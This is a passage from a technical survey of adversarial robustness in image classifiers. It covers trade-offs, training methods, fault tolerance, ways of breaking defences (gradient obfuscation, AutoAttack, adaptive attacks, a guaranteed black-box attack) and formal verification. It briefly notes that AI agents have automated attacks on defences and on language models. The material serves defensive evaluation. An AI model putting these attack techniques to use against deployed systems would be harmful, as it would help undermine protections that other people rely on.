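Real images have some of the same structure. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the digit, while an adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they used only the strongly related pixels. Adding less strongly related pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

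### Real images are further apart

In the constructed task the two classes overlap, so examples with the same inputs can have different labels. To check whether classes of real images also overlap, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found the closest pair of training images with different labels in each of four datasets. Distances are ℓ∞, on a scale from 0 to 1.

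| Dataset | Attack budget | Closest pair with different labels | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of images with different labels differs by 54 on the 0-to-255 scale in at least one colour value. If an attacker moved both images towards each other by the full budget of 8, they would still be 38 apart.

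A perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if images of different classes are always more than 2r apart and the attacker moves an image by at most r. The classifier gives each image the class of the nearest image whose class is known. An altered image is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct.

But this classifier needs to know every possible image of every class. With only the training images to compare against, it is an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and a new photograph of a cat may be closest to a training photograph of a dog even if no two classes are near each other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets, not all possible images. Distances between photographs are also a poor guide to the artificial images in between. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, some changes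 within the CIFAR-10 budget make an image unrecognisable to people, although no photograph of another class is near it.

The two results are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict exists for some data, and Yang and colleagues gave good evidence that standard image sets are not of that kind. Yang's team attributes the conflict seen on those sets to the way networks learn. Their robust networks did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods. It also raised test accuracy with and without attacks.

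Later results with more data support this view. The generated images that Wu and colleagues used raised clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points each. If the conflict were built into CIFAR-10 as it is into the constructed task, more data could not have improved both so much. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helps clean accuracy when training images are scarce and hurts it on the full datasets, but their full CIFAR-10 set had 50,000 images, a thousandth of what Wu's team used. Most of the loss on CIFAR-10 in older networks therefore seems avoidable with more data and computation. It is still unknown whether the last few points are avoidable too.

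### Methods that promise a better balance

Several recent methods try to recover clean accuracy without extra data. They start from conflicting explanations of why it is lost.

In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) argue that networks learn the hardest adversarial images too well, not too poorly as many earlier researchers thought. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, successful attacks changed the class scores less than unsuccessful ones. The network already treated the clean and altered images as nearly the same, so they concluded that the boundary between classes was in the wrong place. Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty that makes the scores change evenly along the path from the clean image to the altered one. If a score is 8 at the start and 4 at the end, the penalty pulls it towards 6 at the midpoint.

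*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual attack budget is enough to change the network's answer. Using weaker attacks on these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and it improved clean accuracy when the attack strength was chosen well. The paper's method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks on such images. It also adds a penalty that compares the network's answers on blends of two altered versions of each image.

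Generalist takes a different approach and splits the work between two copies of the network. As Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalist++*, one copy trains on clean images and the other on adversarial ones. A third set of weights keeps a running average of both:

average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × (γ × adversarial copy + (1 − γ) × clean copy)

Here γ sets the adversarial copy's share of the average. After 75 of the 120 passes through the data, the program starts copying the average back into both networks at regular intervals so that they don't drift too far apart. The user keeps only the average, which is no larger than an ordinary network.

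The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack. RPAT and RAAT share a baseline, and Generalist has its own.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training (baseline for RPAT and RAAT) | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| PGD training (baseline for Generalist) | 84.32% | 44.37% |
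| Generalist | 89.09% | 46.07% |

RPAT and RAAT each improve clean and robust accuracy by about one percentage point or less. An ordinary ResNet-18 has 93.02% clean accuracy in Bunzel's comparison, so RAAT recovers less than one of the ten points its baseline lost. The strongest versions of the two methods also perform almost equally well on a close relative of ResNet-18. RAAT reaches 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, while Wang and Liu report 82.63% and 51.00% for RPAT.

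Generalist recovers more than half of the lost clean accuracy, but the baseline it was compared with had unusually low robust accuracy. Simply averaging the weights during PGD training gave 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy in Wang and Liu's comparison, again on the close relative of ResNet-18. Compared with that, Generalist gains 5.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.8 points of robust accuracy, which is a good trade-off for many users. The gains were also smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 improved from 64.02% to 65.48% clean accuracy and from 34.96% to 35.88% robust accuracy.

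None of the three has nearly as large an effect as 50 million generated images. Consistent with this, a theorem in the RAAT paper shows that in a simplified model with two bell-shaped classes, enough unlabelled data closes the gap between ordinary and robust learning.

### Weaker against other attacks

Training for one budget can also leave a network weaker under another. In the Generalist experiments, a ResNet-18 trained only against ℓ∞ attacks had 56.99% robust accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Averaging one copy trained on ℓ∞ attacks with another trained on ℓ2 attacks raised this to 65.09%, and slightly improved robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks too. Adding a third copy trained on clean images raised clean accuracy from 86.94% to 88.03% but lowered robust accuracy under both budgets.

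Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) warned in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that adversarial training tends to make a network's other weaknesses worse. This matters especially for faults in the weights, because a designer might reasonably expect a "robust" network to withstand those too.

### More fragile under hardware faults

Evidence that adversarially trained networks tolerate faults less well has built up since 2019. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) reported this effect, but it judged fault tolerance by the difference between training and test accuracy. This measure is indirect, and the difference can be large for reasons unrelated to faults.

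*Mind the Scaling Factors* reports the largest direct test, with millions of bit-flip experiments on a real chip. The faults struck the numbers entering the chip's multipliers, and a failure meant that the network's answer differed from its fault-free answer. Averaged over all the fault settings, the failure rate rose from 29% with ordinary training to 47% with adversarial training for a ResNet-20, and from 22% to 43% for a ResNet-56. The fault rates were severe, affecting up to one computation in ten, so these figures are useful for comparing networks but don't predict failures in normal use.

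The study traces the difference to the quantization step size. In some layers, the step was about seven times as large in the adversarially trained networks as in the ordinary ones, so the same bit flip caused an error about seven times as large.

The proposed remedy was much stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights. It brought the step sizes back to ordinary levels, with these results:

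| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Failures, activation faults | Failures, weight faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ordinary | 92.03% | 1.04% | 39% | 19% |
| ResNet-20, adversarial | 81.58% | 72.85% | 64% | 30% |
| ResNet-20, adversarial with strong decay | 77.72% | 70.36% | 47% | 33% |
| ResNet-56, ordinary | 92.94% | 4.53% | 28% | 17% |
| ResNet-56, adversarial | 82.71% | 72.72% | 56% | 30% |
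| ResNet-56, adversarial with strong decay | 83.37% | 74.72% | 42% | 31% |

Strong weight decay removed about a quarter of the failures from activation faults but slightly increased those from weight faults. It also lowered the smaller network's clean accuracy by almost four points and slightly raised the larger one's. If large step sizes fully explained the difference between ordinary and adversarial training, returning them to normal should have removed it. The study's explanation is that weight decay does not directly shrink the normalization settings. Another possible reason, which Stutz and colleagues gave for random bit flips, is that the network gains no robustness if the weights and the errors shrink in proportion.

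Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested a different fault, weights stuck at zero, in a small MNIST classifier. They set another 10% of the weights to zero at each stage. The adversarially trained network began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the gap in their accuracy was clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed.

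The size of this effect is very uncertain. With faults setting 40% of the weights to zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70% accuracy over five runs. The standard deviation was 31 points, so the average could easily be off by 14 points or more. Pruning, which removes the smallest weights before any faults occur, had no consistent effect. At the same fault rate, accuracy was 94% after removing 40% of the weights and 72% after removing 80%.

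Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes to a carefully chosen position, which faults then disturb. They say their results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The three direct tests, including an earlier one on small shifts in the weights, used different faults and all found an effect in the same direction. The tests covered only small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so designers should measure the effect on their own network instead of relying on a published figure.

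### Training for both at once

In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) attacked a four-layer MNIST network by making small changes to its weights and altering its inputs at the same time. Adversarial training on inputs made the network more sensitive to weight changes than ordinary training did, and training against weight changes helped only slightly with input attacks. The researchers also proposed a way to protect against both.

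One remedy adds a penalty based on the margin, the difference between the scores of two classes. Suppose every weight in the second layer may shift by up to 0.01, and the activations entering that layer add up to 10. Each of the layer's outputs can then change by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If the absolute weights leading into any neuron of the third layer add up to at most 5, that neuron's output can change by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the absolute differences between the final layer's weights for the two classes add up to 4, the margin can change by at most 0.5 × 4 = 2.

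Large weights in later layers multiply errors from earlier ones, so training can reduce the worst-case error by penalizing large weights. The full penalty covers changes in every layer, with one term for inputs and another for weights. Tsai and colleagues got their best result by adding only the weight term to adversarial training. This improved a combined score, which covers accuracy under a range of limits on input and weight changes, by about 24%. However, the networks were trained with different limits on input changes, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement. The weight changes were also much smaller than those a flipped sign bit causes.

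### Time and computing power

Most of the extra computation in robust training goes into finding perturbations. Ordinary training needs one pass per step, where a pass means running a batch of examples through the network and computing a gradient. The number of passes each other method needs follows from how it works.

| Training method | Passes per training step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
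| Random bit flips | 2 |
| Adversarial images, one attack step (FGSM) | 2 |
| Adversarial images, 7 attack steps (PGD) | 8 |
| Adversarial images, 10 attack steps (PGD) | 11 |
| Generalist with a clean and an adversarial copy | 12 |
| Adversarial bit flips, 10 attack rounds | 12 |
| Generalist with three copies | 23 |
| Clean and adversarial images, 40 attack steps (Dangarikar and Merkel) | 42 |

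Generalist's second copy trains on clean data, which needs only one pass, so the method improves clean accuracy with about 9% more computation than PGD training alone. Adding a third copy that trains on its own attacks nearly doubles the total. RPAT needs two more passes than PGD training, one for the clean image and one for the midpoint. RAAT's penalty requires attacking two versions of every image, which roughly doubles the work, and its designers describe the amount of computation as an important remaining problem.

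The number of training steps matters as much as the computation each one takes. For ImageNet, Generalist reduced the attack from ten steps to three to save computation, but doubled the number of passes through the data. With two copies of the network, the total is about ten times the computation of an ordinary run of the original length. Adding millions of generated images takes still more computation, because a network needs a long run to benefit from them. For language models, perturbing embeddings instead of searching for hostile text saves much more computation than any of these choices.

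A developer pays for the training computation once. Lower accuracy on clean inputs makes errors more likely every time someone uses the network, so for a widely used system the accuracy loss usually matters more.

### When eight points are worth paying

Whether to accept the loss depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 95.5% of clean images and never on attacked ones. A robust network is right on 87.5% of clean images and 53.4% of attacked ones, which is close to Bunzel's averages for CIFAR-10. Let q be the share of images that someone has attacked. The robust network loses 8 points on the clean share and gains 53.4 on the attacked share, so it makes fewer mistakes overall when

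53.4 × q > 8 × (1 − q)

The network trained to withstand attacks is the better choice when q, the share of images under attack, is above 8/(8 + 53.4), or about 13%. If 130 of 1,000 images are under attack, each network gets about 831 right. With fewer attacks, the ordinary network is the better choice.

The same calculation with Bunzel's averages gives a very different answer for each test:

| Test | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Break-even share of attacked images |
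|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 76.4 points | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 points | 53.4 points | 12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 46.7 points | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 points | 32.1 points | 35% |

These figures assume that an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, which is nearly true. The ordinary ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 in *Mind the Scaling Factors* kept 1.04% and 4.53% accuracy under an attack that could change each colour value by at most 2. The break-even share is 13% for both networks when calculated from the measured accuracies of the ordinary and adversarially trained versions. It is lower for better robust networks, and just under 5% when Wu and colleagues' large Vision Transformer is compared with the best ordinary network.

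Few systems face attacks on one input in eight, so the loss is hard to justify if all mistakes are equally costly. Often they are not. If a mistake on an attacked image does k times as much harm as a mistake on a clean one, the threshold becomes

q = 8/(8 + 53.4k)

If an error caused by an attack is 10 times as harmful as an ordinary error, robust training is worthwhile once attacks make up 1.5% of inputs. If it is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.15%. For a service that sorts holiday photographs, the two kinds of error are probably about equally harmful and attacks are very rare, so it should use the ordinary network. For a scanner that looks for weapons in luggage, missing a disguised weapon could be thousands of times worse than a false alarm that leads to a manual search.

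But the calculation treats attacks as random, while an attacker can choose where and how often to try. At a robust accuracy of 53.4%, the model still misclassifies 46.6% of images under attack. If an attacker tries five different images and the outcomes are independent, at least one attempt succeeds about 96% of the time. When a single success is enough to cause harm, adversarial training at this level delays the attacker by only a few attempts, so the operator also needs to limit how many attempts anyone can make.

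## Testing the trained network by attack

Stutz and colleagues tested an unprotected CIFAR-10 network with two attacks that each flipped 320 bits. An untargeted attack, which only tried to raise the loss, left the error at 8.54%, while a targeted attack, which pushed every image towards one chosen class, raised it to 91.18%. Anyone who ran only the untargeted attack would have concluded that 320 flips had little effect.

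The untargeted attack had the same budget as the targeted one and access to the same weights, so it could have chosen the same flips. The low error it caused therefore came from a poor search, not from a robust network. Any test by attack has this weakness, because the accuracy left after an attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

### Why the untargeted search failed

The targeted attack directly pushes the network to give every image the same answer, which is wrong about 90% of the time when there are ten classes. The untargeted attack does not push toward a particular answer. According to Stutz and colleagues, it easily gets stuck at a poor solution if the step size is wrong, and it works only with rescaled gradients and momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next.

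The loss may be part of the problem, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and a search can raise the average by making the network extremely wrong on a few images. If 5 images out of 100 have a loss of 40 each and the rest have none, the average loss is 2 and the error is 5%. If the network instead gives the correct class a probability of 45% and another class 55% on every image, the average loss is only 0.8, but the error is 100%.

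Attacking fewer weights sometimes did more damage. On the network trained with clipping, a targeted attack on all layers produced an error of 35.20%, while an attack on the first layer alone produced 60.76%. An attacker with access to every layer can flip bits only in the first, so the lower figure again shows that the search missed a stronger attack. The older bit search understated the error of the adversarially trained network by even more. With 640 flips, the error was 25.91% under that search and 77.43% in the worst of the 80 runs by Stutz's team.

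### Misleading gradients

Attacks on images can fail just as badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested a defended CIFAR-10 network with 93.52% clean accuracy. One gradient attack left its accuracy at 89.48%, while another with the same budget reduced it to 0%.

The first of those attacks used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. If zᵢ is the score for class i, pᵢ is its probability and y is the correct class, the gradient is

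−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over the other classes

Suppose the correct class scores 10 points more than each of the others. The other classes then each have a probability of about 0.00005, which is small but still gives the gradient a direction. Multiplying all the scores by 20 doesn't change the network's answers, but it widens the gap to 200 points. The other probabilities fall to about 10^−87, too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores them as zero. Every term in the gradient is then zero, and projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a defended network with almost this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

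In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the network, but seven relied on misleading gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

Some defences use operations that have no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so a small change usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Their attack lowered accuracy from a claimed 50% to 0% for a network with the encoding alone, and from a claimed 80% to 30% for one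 that also had adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves well above 30%.

Other defences make random changes to the image or the network, so a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Attackers get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible, but averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

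Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long chain of computations, such as repeatedly cleaning up the image before classifying it. The attacker can compute the gradient using a simpler approximation of the chain, or search over a different set of variables.

### Signs that the attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
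- A black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, beats a white-box attack, which has full access.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker has an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't noticeably increase the attack's success.

In each case, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist. A white-box attacker, for instance, can ignore the extra information and do whatever a black-box attacker does, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. Yet in its designers' own tests, thermometer encoding with adversarial training had an accuracy of 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples generated on another network.

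Attacking with a large budget is a similarly simple check. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Accuracy far above 10% at that budget would prove that the attack was inadequate.

A network can show none of these signs and still have misleading gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as conclusive, especially for defences that add random noise. Well-established methods need checking too. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review accompanied by testing software, cites evidence that even TRADES can produce misleading gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and values of β.

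### What AutoAttack's four attacks add

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune an attack for each network. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

The first attack is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. The user therefore doesn't have to guess a good step size.

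The second uses Auto-PGD with a different loss and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The basic version of this loss is

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5, so inflating a network's scores can't hide its gradient. The targeted version uses a slightly different formula to compare the correct class with the one the attacker chose.

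FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, rather than the change that produces the highest loss within a size limit. It still uses gradients, but it sometimes works where PGD fails because the gradients are misleading. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified.

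The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under each attack, at or very close to a budget of 8/255. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
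| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks gave nearly the same results, and all of them beat random search. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB found no adversarial examples and random search did best, which is one of the warning signs.

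Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was more than ten percentage points lower. In the exception it was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks, coming within 12 points of the best attack on every network. Each of the other three was at least 59 points behind the best on some network.

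On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest attack on all nine networks, including the one trained by Mądry and colleagues. It left that network with 88.56% accuracy, compared with 90.57% for both versions of Auto-PGD. The network is clearly still robust, so a warning sign like this is a reason to improve the weaker attack rather than to dismiss the defence as worthless.

AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, but its designers call it a minimum test. An attack designed for a specific defence can lower that defence's score further, as happened with MeanSparse.

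### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020, nearly all papers proposing a defence included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without adjusting it for the new one.

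k-Winners-Take-All is the clearest case, because its designers deliberately made the gradient useless. In the version tested, each layer keeps the largest 10% of its activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which activations survive, so the loss jumps up and down. The designers reported 13.1% robust accuracy for the defence alone and 50.0% with adversarial training.

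Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the original test. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss near clean images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient describes the loss only within the stretch where it is computed, so at each step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the defence alone and 0.16% for the defence combined with adversarial training.

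The attack needs about two million gradients per image, but Athalye and colleagues argue that extra computation shouldn't count as robustness, so a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. AutoAttack had already reduced a k-Winners-Take-All network to 18.50% accuracy, though possibly not the same version. The defence also made adversarial training worse, because the attack used during training failed to find the most harmful images and the network never learned to resist them.

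Sometimes the attacker has to change the goal as well as the gradient. One detector added random noise to each image and rejected it if the class scores changed in an unusual way. PGD makes a network abnormally confident in the wrong class, while attacks that seek the smallest change leave the image so close to a boundary that noise changes its class. Both are easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class:

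minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where x′ is the altered image and x_t is the ordinary one. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. Averaging the scores over random noise as well brought detection down to 0%.

The 2020 study concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but AI agents have since automated some of them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the paper and code for each of 51 published defences. The best agent succeeded 21% of the time. A different agent succeeded on 75% of simplified versions written for teaching but only 13% of the real ones, which had messy research code. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and proposed such automated attacks as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

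### The test procedure

Most of this advice comes from Athalye and colleagues, Croce and Hein, and Tramèr and colleagues. Put in order, it gives the following procedure for a network that must withstand altered inputs:

1. Fix the threat model and state a claim that someone else could disprove, such as "90% accuracy under any ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, against an attacker who knows the weights". The attacker should at least know the network's design and training method and be able to query it.
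2. Run standard attacks from several random starting points. Include AutoAttack, and check that more steps no longer raise the loss. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.
3. Design an adaptive attack. Include every part of the defence in the gradient where possible, find the part that matters most, and choose a loss that is higher whenever the attack is closer to success. Keep the attack simple, because it is then easier to see why it fails. If anyone changes the defence afterwards, design a new attack.
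4. Take the worst result for each input. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70, each leaves 60% accuracy, but the network withstands both on only 30 images.
5. Vary the budget. Plot accuracy from no change up to a budget so large that accuracy must collapse, and investigate if the curve flattens early.
6. Try perturbations that were absent from training, such as a different distance measure, and report these results separately.

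For faults in the weights, the tester also draws many random fault patterns. Stutz and colleagues used 50 for each bit error rate and reported the average and the spread. Fifty patterns are enough to estimate the average well but can easily miss a rare, very harmful one. If one pattern in 100 ruins the network, 50 draws have a 61% chance of missing all such patterns, and 299 draws are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

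Testing against deliberate bit flips requires both targeted and untargeted searches, run over all layers together and over the most sensitive layers alone. Stutz and colleagues searched for harmful flips using 100 images, then measured the error on 9,000 others. Testers should report the error under the single worst set of flips, because the same damaged network processes every image.

### Other budgets and other kinds of change

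Adversarial training can transfer between closely related distance measures, so *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) goes too far in stating that it does not transfer between threat models. In the Generalist experiments, a ResNet-18 trained only on ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8/255 still had 56.99% accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The training budget covers every ℓ2 change only up to about 0.03, which means much of the ℓ2 robustness carried over from ℓ∞ training.

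A larger attack budget of the same kind can still greatly reduce accuracy. One classifier that Croce and Hein tested had 47.97% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. An MNIST network that Stutz and colleagues trained on 240 adversarial bit flips had an error of 41.66% at 240 flips and 71.16% at 320.

Robustness to random flips extends much further. A CIFAR-10 network trained with clipping and a bit error rate of 0.1% had an error of 7.59% when tested at a bit error rate of 1.5%, fifteen times the training rate. With clipping alone, the error was 8.14%, so most of this robustness did not depend on the training rate.

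Where the flips occur matters more than their rate. Training a clipped network on flips in its activations cut its error under such flips from 21.58% to 10.16%. Its error under flips in the input fell only from 22.80% to 21.90%, and its error under flips in the weights rose from 7.04% to 7.96%. A designer therefore has to test each part of the network separately.

### Planting weak points before training

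Most tests measure an average over ordinary images and reveal little about the network's weakest points. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, create weak points on purpose. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where testers plant unusual examples, called canaries, in the training data to see what a model reveals about them. Their audit works as follows:

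1. Train a reference network and find the training images that seem closest to a boundary between classes. The estimate subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute gradients from the margin, as in the worst-case formula for a linear classifier.
2. Change the label of each chosen image to the wrong class that the reference network considers most likely.
3. Train a new network by the method under test, and keep only the canaries for which it has learned the wrong label.
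4. Attack each of these canaries with 20 steps of PGD, trying to restore the original, correct answer.

The main measure is the share of learned canaries that the attack restores. Jung and Szyller also record the smallest budget that restores each one. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using 500 training images (1%) as canaries. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

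| Training method | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 36.82% | 337 of 500 | 307 (91.10%) |
| MART | 35.49% | 403 of 500 | 357 (88.59%) |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 490 of 500 | 315 (64.29%) |

The attack restored far more canaries than ordinary attacks broke normal images, and often needed only a small change to do so. For PGD training, half the budget was enough to restore 61.13% of the learned canaries. Retraining with canaries that had been moved closer to the boundary raised the TRADES figure to 73.81%.

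These percentages do not estimate how often an attacker would succeed against real inputs. A canary has the wrong label, while similar images in the training data mostly have the right one, so it is unsurprising that a small change restores the correct answer. Even when Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the wrong labels at random, the attack on a TRADES network restored 52.27% of the few canaries it had learned, but succeeded on only 38.78% of ordinary images. The percentages also make TRADES look better than PGD training because it learned many more of the wrong labels, although the number of canaries restored was almost the same for both.

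The audit is more useful for finding where a network is fragile and for checking certificates, since a single successful attack within a certified distance would disprove the certificate. Jung and Szyller found no such attack on two types of certified network. Adding the canaries lowered the clean accuracy of PGD training from 84.22% to 81.16%, so a developer would need to train a separate copy of the network for the audit.

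### A black-box attack with a guarantee

All the attacks so far may miss an adversarial example that exists. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, prove that their attack must find one within a fixed number of rounds if certain assumptions hold. The attacker sees only the target network's answers, and proceeds as follows:

1. Ask the target to classify a few hundred images similar to the one under attack, and train a small substitute network to give the same answers.
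2. Use the substitute's gradients to find an image, within distance δ of the original, that changes the substitute's answer.
3. Try this image on the target. If the target's answer changes too, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the image and the target's answer to the substitute's training data, shrink the search area around the latest attempt, and repeat.

The proof assumes that the substitute agrees with the target on all its training images, with half the gap between its top two scores always greater than some margin m. It also assumes a limit G on how fast the substitute's scores can change, and that every round finds an image that fools the substitute. Each round shrinks the distance between attempts by a factor t. After a failed attempt, the substitute learns to give that image the target's answer by a clear margin. Eventually the next attempt has to be so close that the substitute's scores can't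 change enough to cross the margin, so the attack must have succeeded before then. The limit is the first whole number n for which

tⁿ ≤ m/(δG)

With the published settings of t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125, and made-up values of m = 0.1 and G = 10, the limit is 252 rounds.

The guarantee doesn't mean that every network has an adversarial example. If the target gives the right answer throughout the search area, no attack can succeed, so at least one assumption must be false. For example, the substitute may stop having adversarial examples in the shrinking area. Chistyakova and Pautov say that a tester can check in practice whether the substitute has learned the answers and whether each round has fooled it.

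In experiments on ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, the attack succeeded on all 100 images in each of eight settings. Several existing black-box attacks also succeeded every time in some settings, but without a guarantee and usually with larger changes to individual colour values. The attack's own changes were still large by the standards of robust training. Their average ℓ∞ distance ranged from 0.050 to 0.070 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.122 to 0.165 on ImageNet, or about 13 to 42 on the 0-to-255 scale. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8 on that scale, and the perfect success rate does not show that the attack would work within it.

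## Proving that no input within the budget succeeds

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, so a proof has to cover every input that the budget allows. There are too many to try one by one, so verification software follows ranges of values through the network and calculates how far the correct class's lead over the other classes could fall.

### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range that must contain it. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The network has two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The score is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.3, and the answer is right as long as the score is positive. Without an attack, the score is 0.3.

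1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does x₁ + x₂. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The first unit minus the second is at least 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. Adding 0.3 gives a lower bound of −0.1.

A negative bound proves nothing, yet the answer is safe. With both units positive, the score simplifies to

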